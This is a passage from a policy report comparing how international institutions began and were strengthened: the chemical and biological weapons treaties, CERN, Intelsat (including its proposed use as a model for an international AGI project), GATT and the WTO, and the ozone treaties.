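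Governments have recently moved a step closer to using the challenge procedure in Article IX. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France and at least one other member submitted a joint request for clarification under that article in March 2026. Such a request obliges the country concerned to answer questions but does not trigger an inspection.

An inspection team might struggle to arrive on time. By mid-2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies. Only 144 either needed no visas for inspectors or had granted or promised the two-year visas that the treaty requires. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years. In 2024, members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors.

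The United States weakened the inspection power at home with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories. The treaty permits neither exception, but no other member has forced the United States to drop them.

The founding text did not protect the organisation's head either. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the first Director-General, José Bustani, with whom it had fallen out. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

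### Naming the attacker by vote

The treaty required the OPCW to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but it did not clearly authorize the staff to name the culprit. This gap became serious with Syria, which joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries had helped to remove them by 2014, but Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

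From 2015, under a Security Council mandate, a joint panel of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the mandate's renewal in 2017. In March 2018 a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and called a special conference of the OPCW's members, who voted 82 to 24 on 27 June to let the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. When an attack happens in another country, OPCW experts may help identify the users if that country asks.

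Abstentions did not count, so the 82 votes in favor were 77% of the total, above the required two-thirds. Russia objected that only the Security Council may assign blame and that the majority was rewriting the treaty. Supporters answered that the treaty already requires the conference to take measures to ensure compliance. The legal question is debatable, but if the members had treated this as an amendment, any one of the 24 opponents could have stopped it. Opponents then resisted paying for the new work, and in November 2018 the conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27.

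In its first report, issued in April 2020, the OPCW's new investigation team blamed Assad's forces for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly given up its stock (Al-Bab, *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, 2021). OPCW members suspended Syria's vote in 2021, the first time they had done this to any member. By January 2026 the investigation team had named the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*.

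The larger breakthrough came from the fall of Assad's government in December 2024, after which the new authorities let inspectors in. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, according to Guldogan's *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (2026). The old government had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs.

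For eleven years, an organisation with the strongest inspection powers in any arms treaty could not find out what Syria, an uncooperative member, was hiding. Its staff did list 26 gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration, but they had resolved only seven by the late summer of 2026.

Unlike routine inspections, part of the Syrian work depends on voluntary funding that donors can withdraw. Britain has given £3.5 million to a trust fund since Assad fell, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, while Koblentz warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. In the same statement, Britain accused Russia of repeatedly using nerve agents and of systematically using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Neither the founding text nor the 2018 vote gives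 the OPCW a way to make a state as powerful as Russia stop.

### A biological ban without inspectors

In the late 1960s, diplomats were negotiating over chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials doubted that they were much use in war. Many governments therefore saw little need to check compliance with a ban, and the Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors anyway.

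The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, no compulsory declarations and no organisation. A member that suspects another of a breach may call for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto. Only Russia has made such a complaint, in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of a biological weapon, but not secret production.

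The Soviet Union signed the treaty and expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right under the treaty to send anyone to check. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues note, the first in 1989. In the toy model of cheating from the opening section, a state that can hide cheating for 14 yearly rounds complies only if it values next year at least 95% as much as this one, and few governments are that patient.

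### The protocol that failed

After the Cold War, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add the verification system its founders had left out. Government experts identified 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and a negotiating group started work on a legally binding protocol in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It provided for declarations, visits to declared laboratories and plants, investigations of suspected violations, and a new organisation resembling the OPCW.

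In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any further revision of it. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. The point about cheating has some merit, since a visit to a declared vaccine plant reveals nothing about an undeclared one, but the draft included investigations on suspicion to deal with undeclared sites. Because the group worked by consensus, the American refusal ended the talks. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year to avoid a complete breakdown. The group has not met since.

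In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to create an Implementation Support Unit with three staff, and in 2022 they added a fourth. The unit organises meetings and collects the voluntary reports that members exchange on their laboratories, though only about half of members submit one. Money has been short even at this scale, and in 2018 unpaid dues forced members to shorten their annual meeting.

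The 2022 conference also set up a working group that put compliance and verification back on the agenda after members had mostly avoided the subject for two decades. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the group's ninth session in August 2026, delegates had made progress on a mechanism to review new science but remained split over controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment. They had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations on seven subjects for the 2027 review conference, so an inspectorate does not seem close.

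### How much did the founding text matter?

The end of the Cold War explains much about the chemical treaty. Soviet leaders had refused intrusive inspection for decades, but in 1987 they accepted mandatory challenge inspections in the chemical talks and signed a missile treaty that let American inspectors into Soviet bases. Without that change, the chemical treaty would probably have had no inspectorate. However, negotiations on the biological protocol failed even though they took place from 1995 to 2001, when relations between the great powers were about as good as they have ever been.

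The technology probably makes inspection less effective and more expensive for biological weapons than for chemical ones, but still useful. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, which means large plants, purchases of raw materials and a stockpile that inspectors can count. A biological weapon can be grown from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines, and its owner can destroy the evidence quickly, so counting stocks would achieve little. Inspectors with enough access can still learn a good deal. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq found that the country had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme. However, those inspectors had rights that the Security Council imposed on a defeated state, which no ordinary treaty would match.

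Chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators, opened plants for trial inspections and then lobbied for the treaty, because they wanted to end any association with poison gas and feared the trade restrictions on countries outside it. American drug and biotechnology companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol, because a competitor might learn a great deal from one sample of a production strain. Biodefence officials also had secrets to protect. Treaty design partly explains the companies' attitudes. The chemical treaty gave companies a commercial reason to support it, but when the biological protocol was negotiated, drug and biotechnology companies already had free trade with every member.

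The biological treaty's founding text helps explain why it still has no inspectors, though not why it began without them, since the text only recorded what governments would accept in 1972. In the chemical talks, a state that wanted the ban had to accept the inspectorate too. By 1995 every party to the biological treaty already had the ban, so the United States could reject inspections without losing it. Decision rules also mattered, because the OPCW needed only a two-thirds majority to gain its power to name attackers and did so despite 24 opponents, while a single opponent could block agreement in the biological talks.

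Keeping chemical and biological weapons in one negotiation might have produced inspectors for both, but it might also have delayed any biological ban until the 1990s. Whether the early ban was worth having depends on how much it restrained governments other than the Soviet one, which is hard to know without inspectors.

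## CERN and Intelsat: bodies founded around a shared, costly facility

The nuclear agency could start with a few inspectors and small reactors, but a particle accelerator is useless until it is fully paid for, and a satellite network needs rockets and satellites before it can carry calls. Governments founded CERN and Intelsat to build such facilities, so the two are a good test of whether an institution needs large-scale funding from the start. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first global satellite network. In both cases, governments set up a temporary body first and settled the permanent terms later.

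### CERN's planning council

In the late 1940s, American physicists were getting accelerators that no single European country could afford. European physicists wanted to compete, and a joint laboratory would also bring together peoples who had just been at war. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s, writes in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that twelve governments backed the idea at a UNESCO meeting in Paris in 1951.

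An agreement opened for signature on 15 February 1952 set up a temporary council to plan the laboratory and deliver a report. The council needed more time than the agreement allowed, and governments extended it on 30 June 1953, according to the preamble in the Dutch government's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953). The permanent treaty opened for signature the next day. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) took effect on 29 September 1954, and the permanent Council first met eight days later. By then the planners had chosen Geneva for its central position and Swiss neutrality, and builders had broken ground.

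Unlike the preparatory commissions for nuclear energy and chemical weapons, CERN's planning council started work before states had agreed on a treaty, and its report became the basis for that treaty. A government that joined the council in 1952 risked only planning costs and could still decline to pay for the laboratory.

### Paying for the accelerators

The CERN Convention named the two accelerators that members would build, so governments knew what they were funding. The smaller, a synchrocyclotron, began working in 1957, and the larger, a proton synchrotron, in 1959.

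Each CERN member's share of the cost is based on its net national income, averaged over the three preceding years. Until the late 1980s CERN used a simple average, so a country whose income fell from 120 to 100 to 80 paid as if it still earned 100. CERN now gives more weight to recent trends. The original Convention capped the share any one member could pay, which reassured the largest economies that they would not pay for the project alone.

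CERN's members funded it year by year rather than paying the whole cost at the start. Under the *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*, the Director-General submits an annual budget to the Council for approval. The programme lasted because members were legally obliged to keep paying. No member could give notice of withdrawal until the Convention had been in force for seven years, that is, until late 1961. Both accelerators were working by then, so the founders had in effect committed to stay until the facility was built.

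CERN grew a good deal after that without a new founding bargain. Membership rose from 12 states to 23 by early 2024, while each member's payment stayed about level or fell in real terms. Amending the Convention requires unanimity and ratification by every member, and members have done it only once, in 1971, when the laboratory expanded into France. They rarely needed to amend it because it already let the Council approve new accelerators. The nuclear agency also benefited from a founding text that allowed more than its members used at first.

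The largest contributors asked for more protection as poorer countries joined. Most decisions formally need two-thirds of the members, with one vote each. In 1991 the Council decided that recommendations from its finance committee should also have the backing of members that pay 55% of the budget, and it later raised this to 70%. Britain considered leaving in the 1980s and made an outside review of CERN's management a condition of staying. Llewellyn Smith, a former head of CERN with reasons to prefer fewer reviews, counts this as the only major review of its kind. He contrasts CERN's experience with that of the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. Historians attribute the cancellation partly to almost continuous reviews by the Department of Energy.

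### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat began with a much more unequal bargain. President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite network in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe the American motives in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Their account draws largely on published histories and may be slightly too favorable to Intelsat, since they recommend it as a model.

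The US government wanted a quick success in the one part of the space race where it led, and it wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. The telephone company AT&T planned its own network of medium-altitude satellites, which would mainly have served the profitable routes between rich countries. In 1962 Congress instead created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a public mandate, to build a global network with other nations.

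The United States chose to negotiate with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia outside the UN because it feared Soviet delay and a rule of one vote per country there. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms available. The parties signed interim agreements on 20 August 1964, two years after the American law.

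The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) made members joint owners of the satellites and divided the cost by quotas, which negotiators based on expected telephone traffic. Of the estimated $200 million, the American quota of 61% came to $122 million, Britain's 8.4% to $16.8 million and the Vatican's 0.05% to $100,000. No member had to pay more than its share of the estimate unless it agreed to. COMSAT, which managed the system, had already raised $200 million from investors, so the United States could have paid for the whole system itself.

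Each Intelsat member's votes matched its quota. Newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below $61 \times 0.83 \approx 50.6\%$, which let the United States block any decision by itself. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, which could have fallen to just under half.) To pass fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the United States also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 between them, so at the outset at least one European member had to agree.

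If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days over the first satellites, their budget, contracts or launches, the United States needed only 8.5 votes beyond its own. The three non-European allies together had exactly that many. Once a new member joined and diluted their quotas, they fell slightly short, and the United States needed one more small partner.

The Intelsat agreements took effect on the day they opened for signature, as soon as two governments had signed without reservations. The first satellite, Early Bird, launched in April 1965 under a contract that COMSAT had placed before the agreements existed. Coverage reached all the continents in 1969, about two years later than planned.

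### What the United States gave up

The interim text required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and members were to aim for a new agreement in force by 1970. Delegations met in 1969 and 1970 without reaching agreement until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. A final conference agreed on the text in May 1971, and the definitive agreements took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than planned. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) reproduces the main treaty.

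| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American voting weight | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | No more than 40% on the Board of Governors |
| Can the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | No, it needs three other governors |
| One vote per country | Nowhere | In the Assembly of Parties and the Meeting of Signatories |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT under contract for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
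| Members' separate international satellites | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Allowed after consultation |

Blocking a measure on Intelsat's Board took at least four governors, because the Board could also pass one if all but three of its members voted for it, whatever their voting weight. The Assembly could only make recommendations on separate systems, including on whether a new network would do Intelsat significant economic harm.

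In 1964 the United States promised to renegotiate later in exchange for a fast agreement on its own terms. It expected its position to weaken, since all the negotiators thought that the American technical lead would shrink and Europe would bargain harder. The United States accepted this because it cared most about the early choices, above all the choice of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, so that poorer countries could join. It had them by 1971, and a later vote was unlikely to reverse that. This fits Pierson's point that the first steps matter most.

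Still, the United States was not legally required to sign. The interim agreements remained in force until a replacement took effect, and a replacement needed the approval of members holding two-thirds of the quotas, so none could pass without American consent. The United States most likely agreed because refusing would have done it more harm than good. It had built Intelsat to win friends abroad, and several European countries wanted satellites of their own. Signing also left it with the largest vote on the Board, six more years of management by COMSAT, and a rule that contracts go to the best bid, which suited American manufacturers.

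Intelsat became less important once others could afford such a facility. It faced competition from regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Before Intelsat was privatised in 2001, a US Congress report argued that no single competitor in a mature market should have the privileges of an intergovernmental body.

### Two kinds of deadline

CERN and Intelsat both began as temporary bodies, and their interim work made the permanent agreements easier to reach. CERN's council produced a plan and a site, and governments signed the full treaty before CERN had an accelerator. Intelsat's network, by contrast, was already carrying calls when its members negotiated their full treaty, so they had years of traffic figures on which to base the shares.

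The deadlines also differed. CERN's planning agreement would expire unless governments renewed it, so doing nothing would have ended the project. Intelsat's deadline only obliged members to talk, and the old terms, which favoured the United States, stayed in force while they did. That protected a network people were using, but it gave the strongest member little reason to hurry and probably contributed to the three-year delay.

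Neither body needed all its money at the start. CERN's planning stage cost little, and Intelsat could pay for its coverage one ocean at a time. Once construction began, though, both needed members who were obliged to pay. A voluntary fund, like the one for the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical assistance, would have been a poor way to finance an accelerator, because a shortfall could have left it half-built.

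### Intelsat as a model for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match the best people at nearly all economically valuable mental work. They offer it alongside better-known ideas such as a "CERN for AI". They assume that any workable plan has to appeal to the United States. Intelsat let the leading state keep control at first while giving allies a share of the returns, access to the technology and some influence over large decisions. A small group could sign an interim agreement quickly, and a later conference could widen the membership and rebalance the votes.

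They argue only that this would be a promising way for governments to build AGI together, not that governments should do so. In a follow-up, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill calls Intelsat his "preferred model" and argues that most of the benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly on AGI development and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

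A serious objection is that the founders of Intelsat were not competing with one another for military dominance. Most were American allies, a few were neutral, and the Soviet Union stayed out. Satellites did have military uses, but governments kept those separate, and armed forces built their own classified systems. Under the 1964 contract rules, members shared inventions except those related to launchers, because the rockets that lift satellites can also carry warheads. The 1973 treaty barred specialised services for military purposes, and CERN's Convention rules out all military work.

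Such a line seems hard to draw in AI. A rocket and a satellite are separate objects, while the same model may be able to write commercial software and plan a cyberattack. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that military uses make the project harder. They suggest limiting it to the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), or giving a few founders full access and later members less. They also hope that AI could help monitor whether anyone uses the shared models for military purposes, which is speculative.

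Restricting membership to close allies answers the objection but limits what the project can achieve. Allies could pool money and talent, but the race with those outside would continue. Having a rival outside Intelsat mattered little in the 1970s, because the Soviet network, Intersputnik, stayed small and endangered nobody. Intelsat also kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, partly because the United States controlled the West's launchers and from 1965 refused to launch competing communications satellites. Advanced chips might give an AI project similar leverage, since making the best ones depends on machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan, but a determined rival would try to build its own.

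Scheduled renegotiation may not carry over to AI either. The United States traded away later influence because it expected its lead to shrink. A country that expects its AI lead to grow has less reason to make that trade, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge. Under Intelsat's rules, it could also keep the interim terms by never agreeing to new ones. An agreement that expires, like CERN's first one, would put more pressure on the leading country, but if it lapsed, the members would have to decide who keeps the trained models.

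## Trade and ozone: treaties that began limited and were strengthened

Governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947 as a stopgap and were still using it 47 years later, because the organisation meant to absorb it never opened. Intelsat's interim terms, by comparison, lasted a little over eight years. GATT had no staff of its own, and a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Governments removed that veto only when they created the World Trade Organization in 1995.

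Protection of the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, also had a weak start. The 1985 convention limited no chemicals, but by 1992 the industrial countries had agreed to stop producing the main ozone-destroying chemicals within about three years.

### The trade organisation that never opened

During the Second World War, American and British officials began planning a trade body to operate alongside the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which became the proposed International Trade Organization (ITO). Its charter would clearly take a long time to negotiate, so a smaller group of countries held parallel talks on immediate tariff cuts. McRae (2021), in *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, explains that the resulting agreement would cover roughly one chapter of the ITO's charter and could be incorporated into it later.

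Fifteen countries started the tariff talks in December 1945, and 23 signed the GATT on 30 October 1947. The deal contained 45,000 tariff concessions covering about a fifth of world trade, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* (1947) reports that the participating countries had handled three-quarters of the world's trade before the war. GATT therefore started with most of the important trading countries and valuable obligations, but no money or staff.

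The ITO's charter was far more ambitious, covering employment, commodity agreements, cartels, foreign investment and services as well as trade barriers. Toye's *The International Trade Organization* describes how it changed as more countries joined the talks. Most of the 56 countries at the final conference, which opened in Havana in November 1947, were poor or regarded themselves as poor, and they wanted to protect new industries with import quotas. The American delegation offered them a non-negotiable package of concessions. It also gave up its plan for weighted voting and accepted weaker protection for foreign investors than American companies wanted. Fifty-three countries signed the result, the Havana Charter, in March 1948.

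The charter then needed the approval of Congress, where those concessions hurt it. Protectionists thought it would lead to a superstate. Business groups that favoured freer trade, such as the National Association of Manufacturers, thought it would do more harm than good. In May 1948 Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, privately gave advisers a good answer to these critics. He said the charter would restrain other countries far more than the United States, because it mostly limited things that Americans did not do anyway. He could not use this argument in public, because other governments would ratify only if they thought they had won a good deal themselves.

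President Truman asked Congress to authorise membership in April 1949 (Truman Library, 1949). By then the charter's main advocates had left the State Department, and from June 1950 the Korean War took up much of Congress's time. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950), Secretary of State Dean Acheson reported that the proposal had "gotten nowhere in Congress". In December he sent embassies a telegram suggesting that they tell other governments it was a bad time to launch large international organisations (U.S. State Department, *Circular telegram*).

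Most other governments had been waiting for Washington. Britain dropped the charter in February 1951. *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, argued that the charter could have no real meaning without the United States.

GATT survived because it did not need the same vote. A 1934 law, which Congress kept renewing, already let the president cut tariffs in exchange for cuts abroad, so the administration could sign GATT on its own authority. If the tariff deal had existed only as a chapter of the charter, it would probably have failed too.

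Still, the charter's failure was a loss, because it would have let countries take disputes to the International Court of Justice for binding findings. Governments accepted nothing comparable in world trade until 1995. Toye also thinks the ITO might have attracted more poor countries than GATT, which gained a reputation as a rich men's club, though he regards any claim about how the ITO would have worked as speculative.

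### Forty-seven provisional years

GATT took effect provisionally on 1 January 1948. Governments promised to apply most of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and they could leave on 60 days' notice.

The United States deliberately kept GATT weak as an institution. Willoughby, in *Confidential Report by the Chairman of the United States Delegation*, told Acheson in 1949 that American policy had been to avoid giving the impression, before Congress voted on the ITO, that GATT's members formed an international organisation. Washington therefore insisted that GATT have no secretariat, so GATT borrowed staff from the ITO's interim commission and repaid the cost. Willoughby saw drawbacks in this, since nobody could start examining a case between sessions, which made the sessions long and meant they needed large delegations.

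After the ITO failed, the Truman administration wanted to fix GATT's lack of a secretariat and its provisional legal status, and in December 1950 it called for a small, flexible organisation. Governments drafted an agreement for one, the Organization for Trade Cooperation, in 1955, but Congress declined to approve that as well. McRae's remark that nobody tried to make GATT permanent before the WTO talks is therefore too strong. GATT's officials formally continued to work for the interim commission for the ITO, which was never established.

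GATT grew through practice. Members set up a council that the text never mentioned, and their number rose from 23 to 128. The text gave each country one vote and provided for majority decisions, and in 1949 members overruled Cuba by 14 votes to 1 in a dispute over tariff preferences. The Cuban delegation then walked out. Members later stopped voting on most matters and decided by consensus instead, which made GATT harder to change in practice than on paper.

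Tariffs fell substantially under this arrangement. The Tokyo Round of negotiations (1973 to 1979) cut the average tariff on industrial goods in nine major markets to 4.7%. Each country recorded its cuts in its own schedule, so lower tariffs did not require new rules.

New rules were much harder to agree. Every member had to accept an amendment to GATT's central articles. Two-thirds of the members could amend most other articles, but only for countries that accepted the change. In the Tokyo Round, governments therefore put new rules on matters such as subsidies and technical standards into separate agreements, known as codes. In most cases only a fairly small number of countries, mainly industrial ones, signed. A country that refused a code lost little, because it kept its rights under GATT.

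### The loser's veto

Under GATT's text, a country with a grievance could complain to the other members, who would investigate, rule on the matter and, if it was serious enough, let that country suspend some of its own tariff concessions in retaliation. The text did not explain how more than 20 governments could investigate together.

In the 1950s, GATT members began to refer disputes to small panels of independent experts. A panel's report had no legal force until the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing country could block it. As *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains, the accused country could also block the creation of a panel.

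Despite this veto, members adopted about 80% of panel reports, according to Rubini (2021). Governments that lost one case expected to bring others, and a country that blocked every ruling against it could hardly ask its partners to accept rulings against them. The 80% figure probably overstates how well the system worked. It leaves out disputes that never produced a report, including any that governments did not raise because they expected a veto, and panels may have softened their findings so that the loser would accept them. GATT members authorised retaliation only once, after the Netherlands complained about American restrictions on dairy imports in the early 1950s.

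Countries used the GATT dispute procedure more over time. Of the 316 complaints listed in the WTO's *GATT disputes*, 6 date from 1965 to 1969, 70 from 1985 to 1989 and 92 from the 1990s. Much of the demand for a better court probably came from countries that had got used to an imperfect one, as advocates of starting small would predict.

### The package of 1994

Governments rewrote the system in the Uruguay Round (1986 to 1994), which created the WTO. Under the WTO's dispute rules, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or they reject it by consensus. That consensus would have to include the country that won, so adoption is practically automatic. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* calls this "negative consensus". In return for losing the veto, a defeated country gained the right to appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body of seven people, three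 of whom hear each case.

Few governments would have accepted this change on its own. The United States wanted rulings that losers could not block, and new rules on services and intellectual property. Its trading partners wanted it to wait for a ruling before punishing them under its own trade laws. Developing countries hoped to sell more textiles and farm goods. *The GATT years* makes the general point that a government can defend a painful concession at home if the same package contains a gain it can point to.

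A country joining the WTO also had to accept nearly all of its agreements, and the old GATT expired a year after the WTO opened. GATT members could turn down the codes of the 1970s and keep their tariff rights, just as members of the biological weapons treaty could turn down inspectors in 2001 and keep the ban. After 1994, however, a country that turned down the new dispute system would have lost its guaranteed access to the largest markets, and practically every GATT member joined the WTO.

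According to the WTO's *Solución de controversias*, members brought more than 300 disputes under the new procedure between January 1995 and October 2003, about as many as GATT handled in its entire existence.

### Appeals into the void

The founders abolished the consensus rule for rulings but kept it for choosing the appeal judges. Whenever the rules call for a decision by the members' dispute body, it must decide by consensus, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. Judges serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. A single member can therefore empty the bench by blocking replacements.

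In 2017 the United States began blocking appointments to the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It complained that the judges had gone beyond their mandate, and the WTO's dispute settlement rules give the complaint some support. Under those rules, rulings may not add to members' obligations and appeals may not take longer than 90 days, a deadline the judges often missed. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear cases.

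The automatic rule now helps the losing country, because members may not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the ruling never takes effect. There had been 25 of these appeals by September 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). That month, for the 100th time, the United States blocked members from starting to select new judges, as McLoone (2026) reported in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Members could perhaps have tried to appoint judges by vote, as some lawyers urged, but they would have risked an American withdrawal.

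The dispute system still partly works. Members have brought 55 new cases since appeals stopped, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and many losing parties choose not to appeal. Since 2020, a group that includes China, Brazil and the European Union has sent its members' appeals to arbitration instead. But reform talks have been slow, and the Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) described a deal as unlikely in late October.

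The consensus rule also caused an older agreement to lapse. Since 1998, members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, but in March 2026 they could not all agree to renew the promise. By May, 60 of the 166 members had made a similar arrangement among themselves, much as GATT's members did with the codes.

### A convention without limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy ozone. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries restricted CFC spray cans within a few years.

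International talks in the early 1980s stalled over what kind of limit to adopt. The countries that had acted on spray cans wanted others to do the same, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity like the one it already had. Each side proposed a rule that would cost it very little.

On 22 March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and a meeting schedule and leaves binding limits to later protocols. Governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, and agreed to resume talks on CFCs, aiming for a protocol by 1987. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole.

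The Vienna Convention took effect in September 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which it was supposed to prepare. So its legal force can't explain the progress toward the protocol. The convention helped mainly by giving governments a date for the next negotiation and a procedure for conducting it.

### Montreal and the adjustment clause

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. American negotiators had wanted to eliminate almost all CFCs, the Europeans had preferred something closer to a freeze, and they compromised on halving them. Industrial countries would freeze their consumption and production of five CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut both by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Countries that used little CFC per person had ten more years to comply.

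Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the halving would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, voted to change it. A government that wanted to weaken the treaty therefore had to build a large coalition.

Tightening the treaty was easier. Article 2(9), in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), requires the secretariat to send out any proposal to change a limit at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties consult scientific and technical assessments and try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote. In the 1987 version, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. Since 1992, the majority has had to include most of the developing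 countries voting and most of the other countries voting.

The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice, as *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* sets out. No parliament has to ratify it. Such a change, called an adjustment, can alter the limits only for chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds a country only after that country ratifies it.

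The parties adjusted the CFC limits twice in five years. The table shows the limits for industrial countries compared with 1986 levels, leaving out small exemptions for essential uses.

| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps for the five original CFCs | 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 75% cut from 1994 |
| Complete end of those CFCs | None | 2000 | 1996 |
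| Halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) | Freeze from 1992 | 50% cut from 1995, end in 2000 | End in 1994 |
| Chemicals added by amendment | Not applicable | Other CFCs and two solvents | Methyl bromide (a pesticide) and HCFCs (temporary substitutes for CFCs) |

Governments agreed the London adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The Copenhagen adjustments became binding in September 1993, ten months after the meeting (United Nations, *Montreal Protocol Handbook*). The 1995 and 1997 adjustments took effect after eight or nine months. Amendments took much longer. The London amendment did not take effect until August 1992, and the United States did not ratify the 1997 amendment until 2003.

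An adjustment can change just one number. Under the 1992 rules, each industrial country's HCFC allowance included 3.1% of its past CFC use. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight", which lowered the ceiling for every industrial country that had accepted the HCFC limits.

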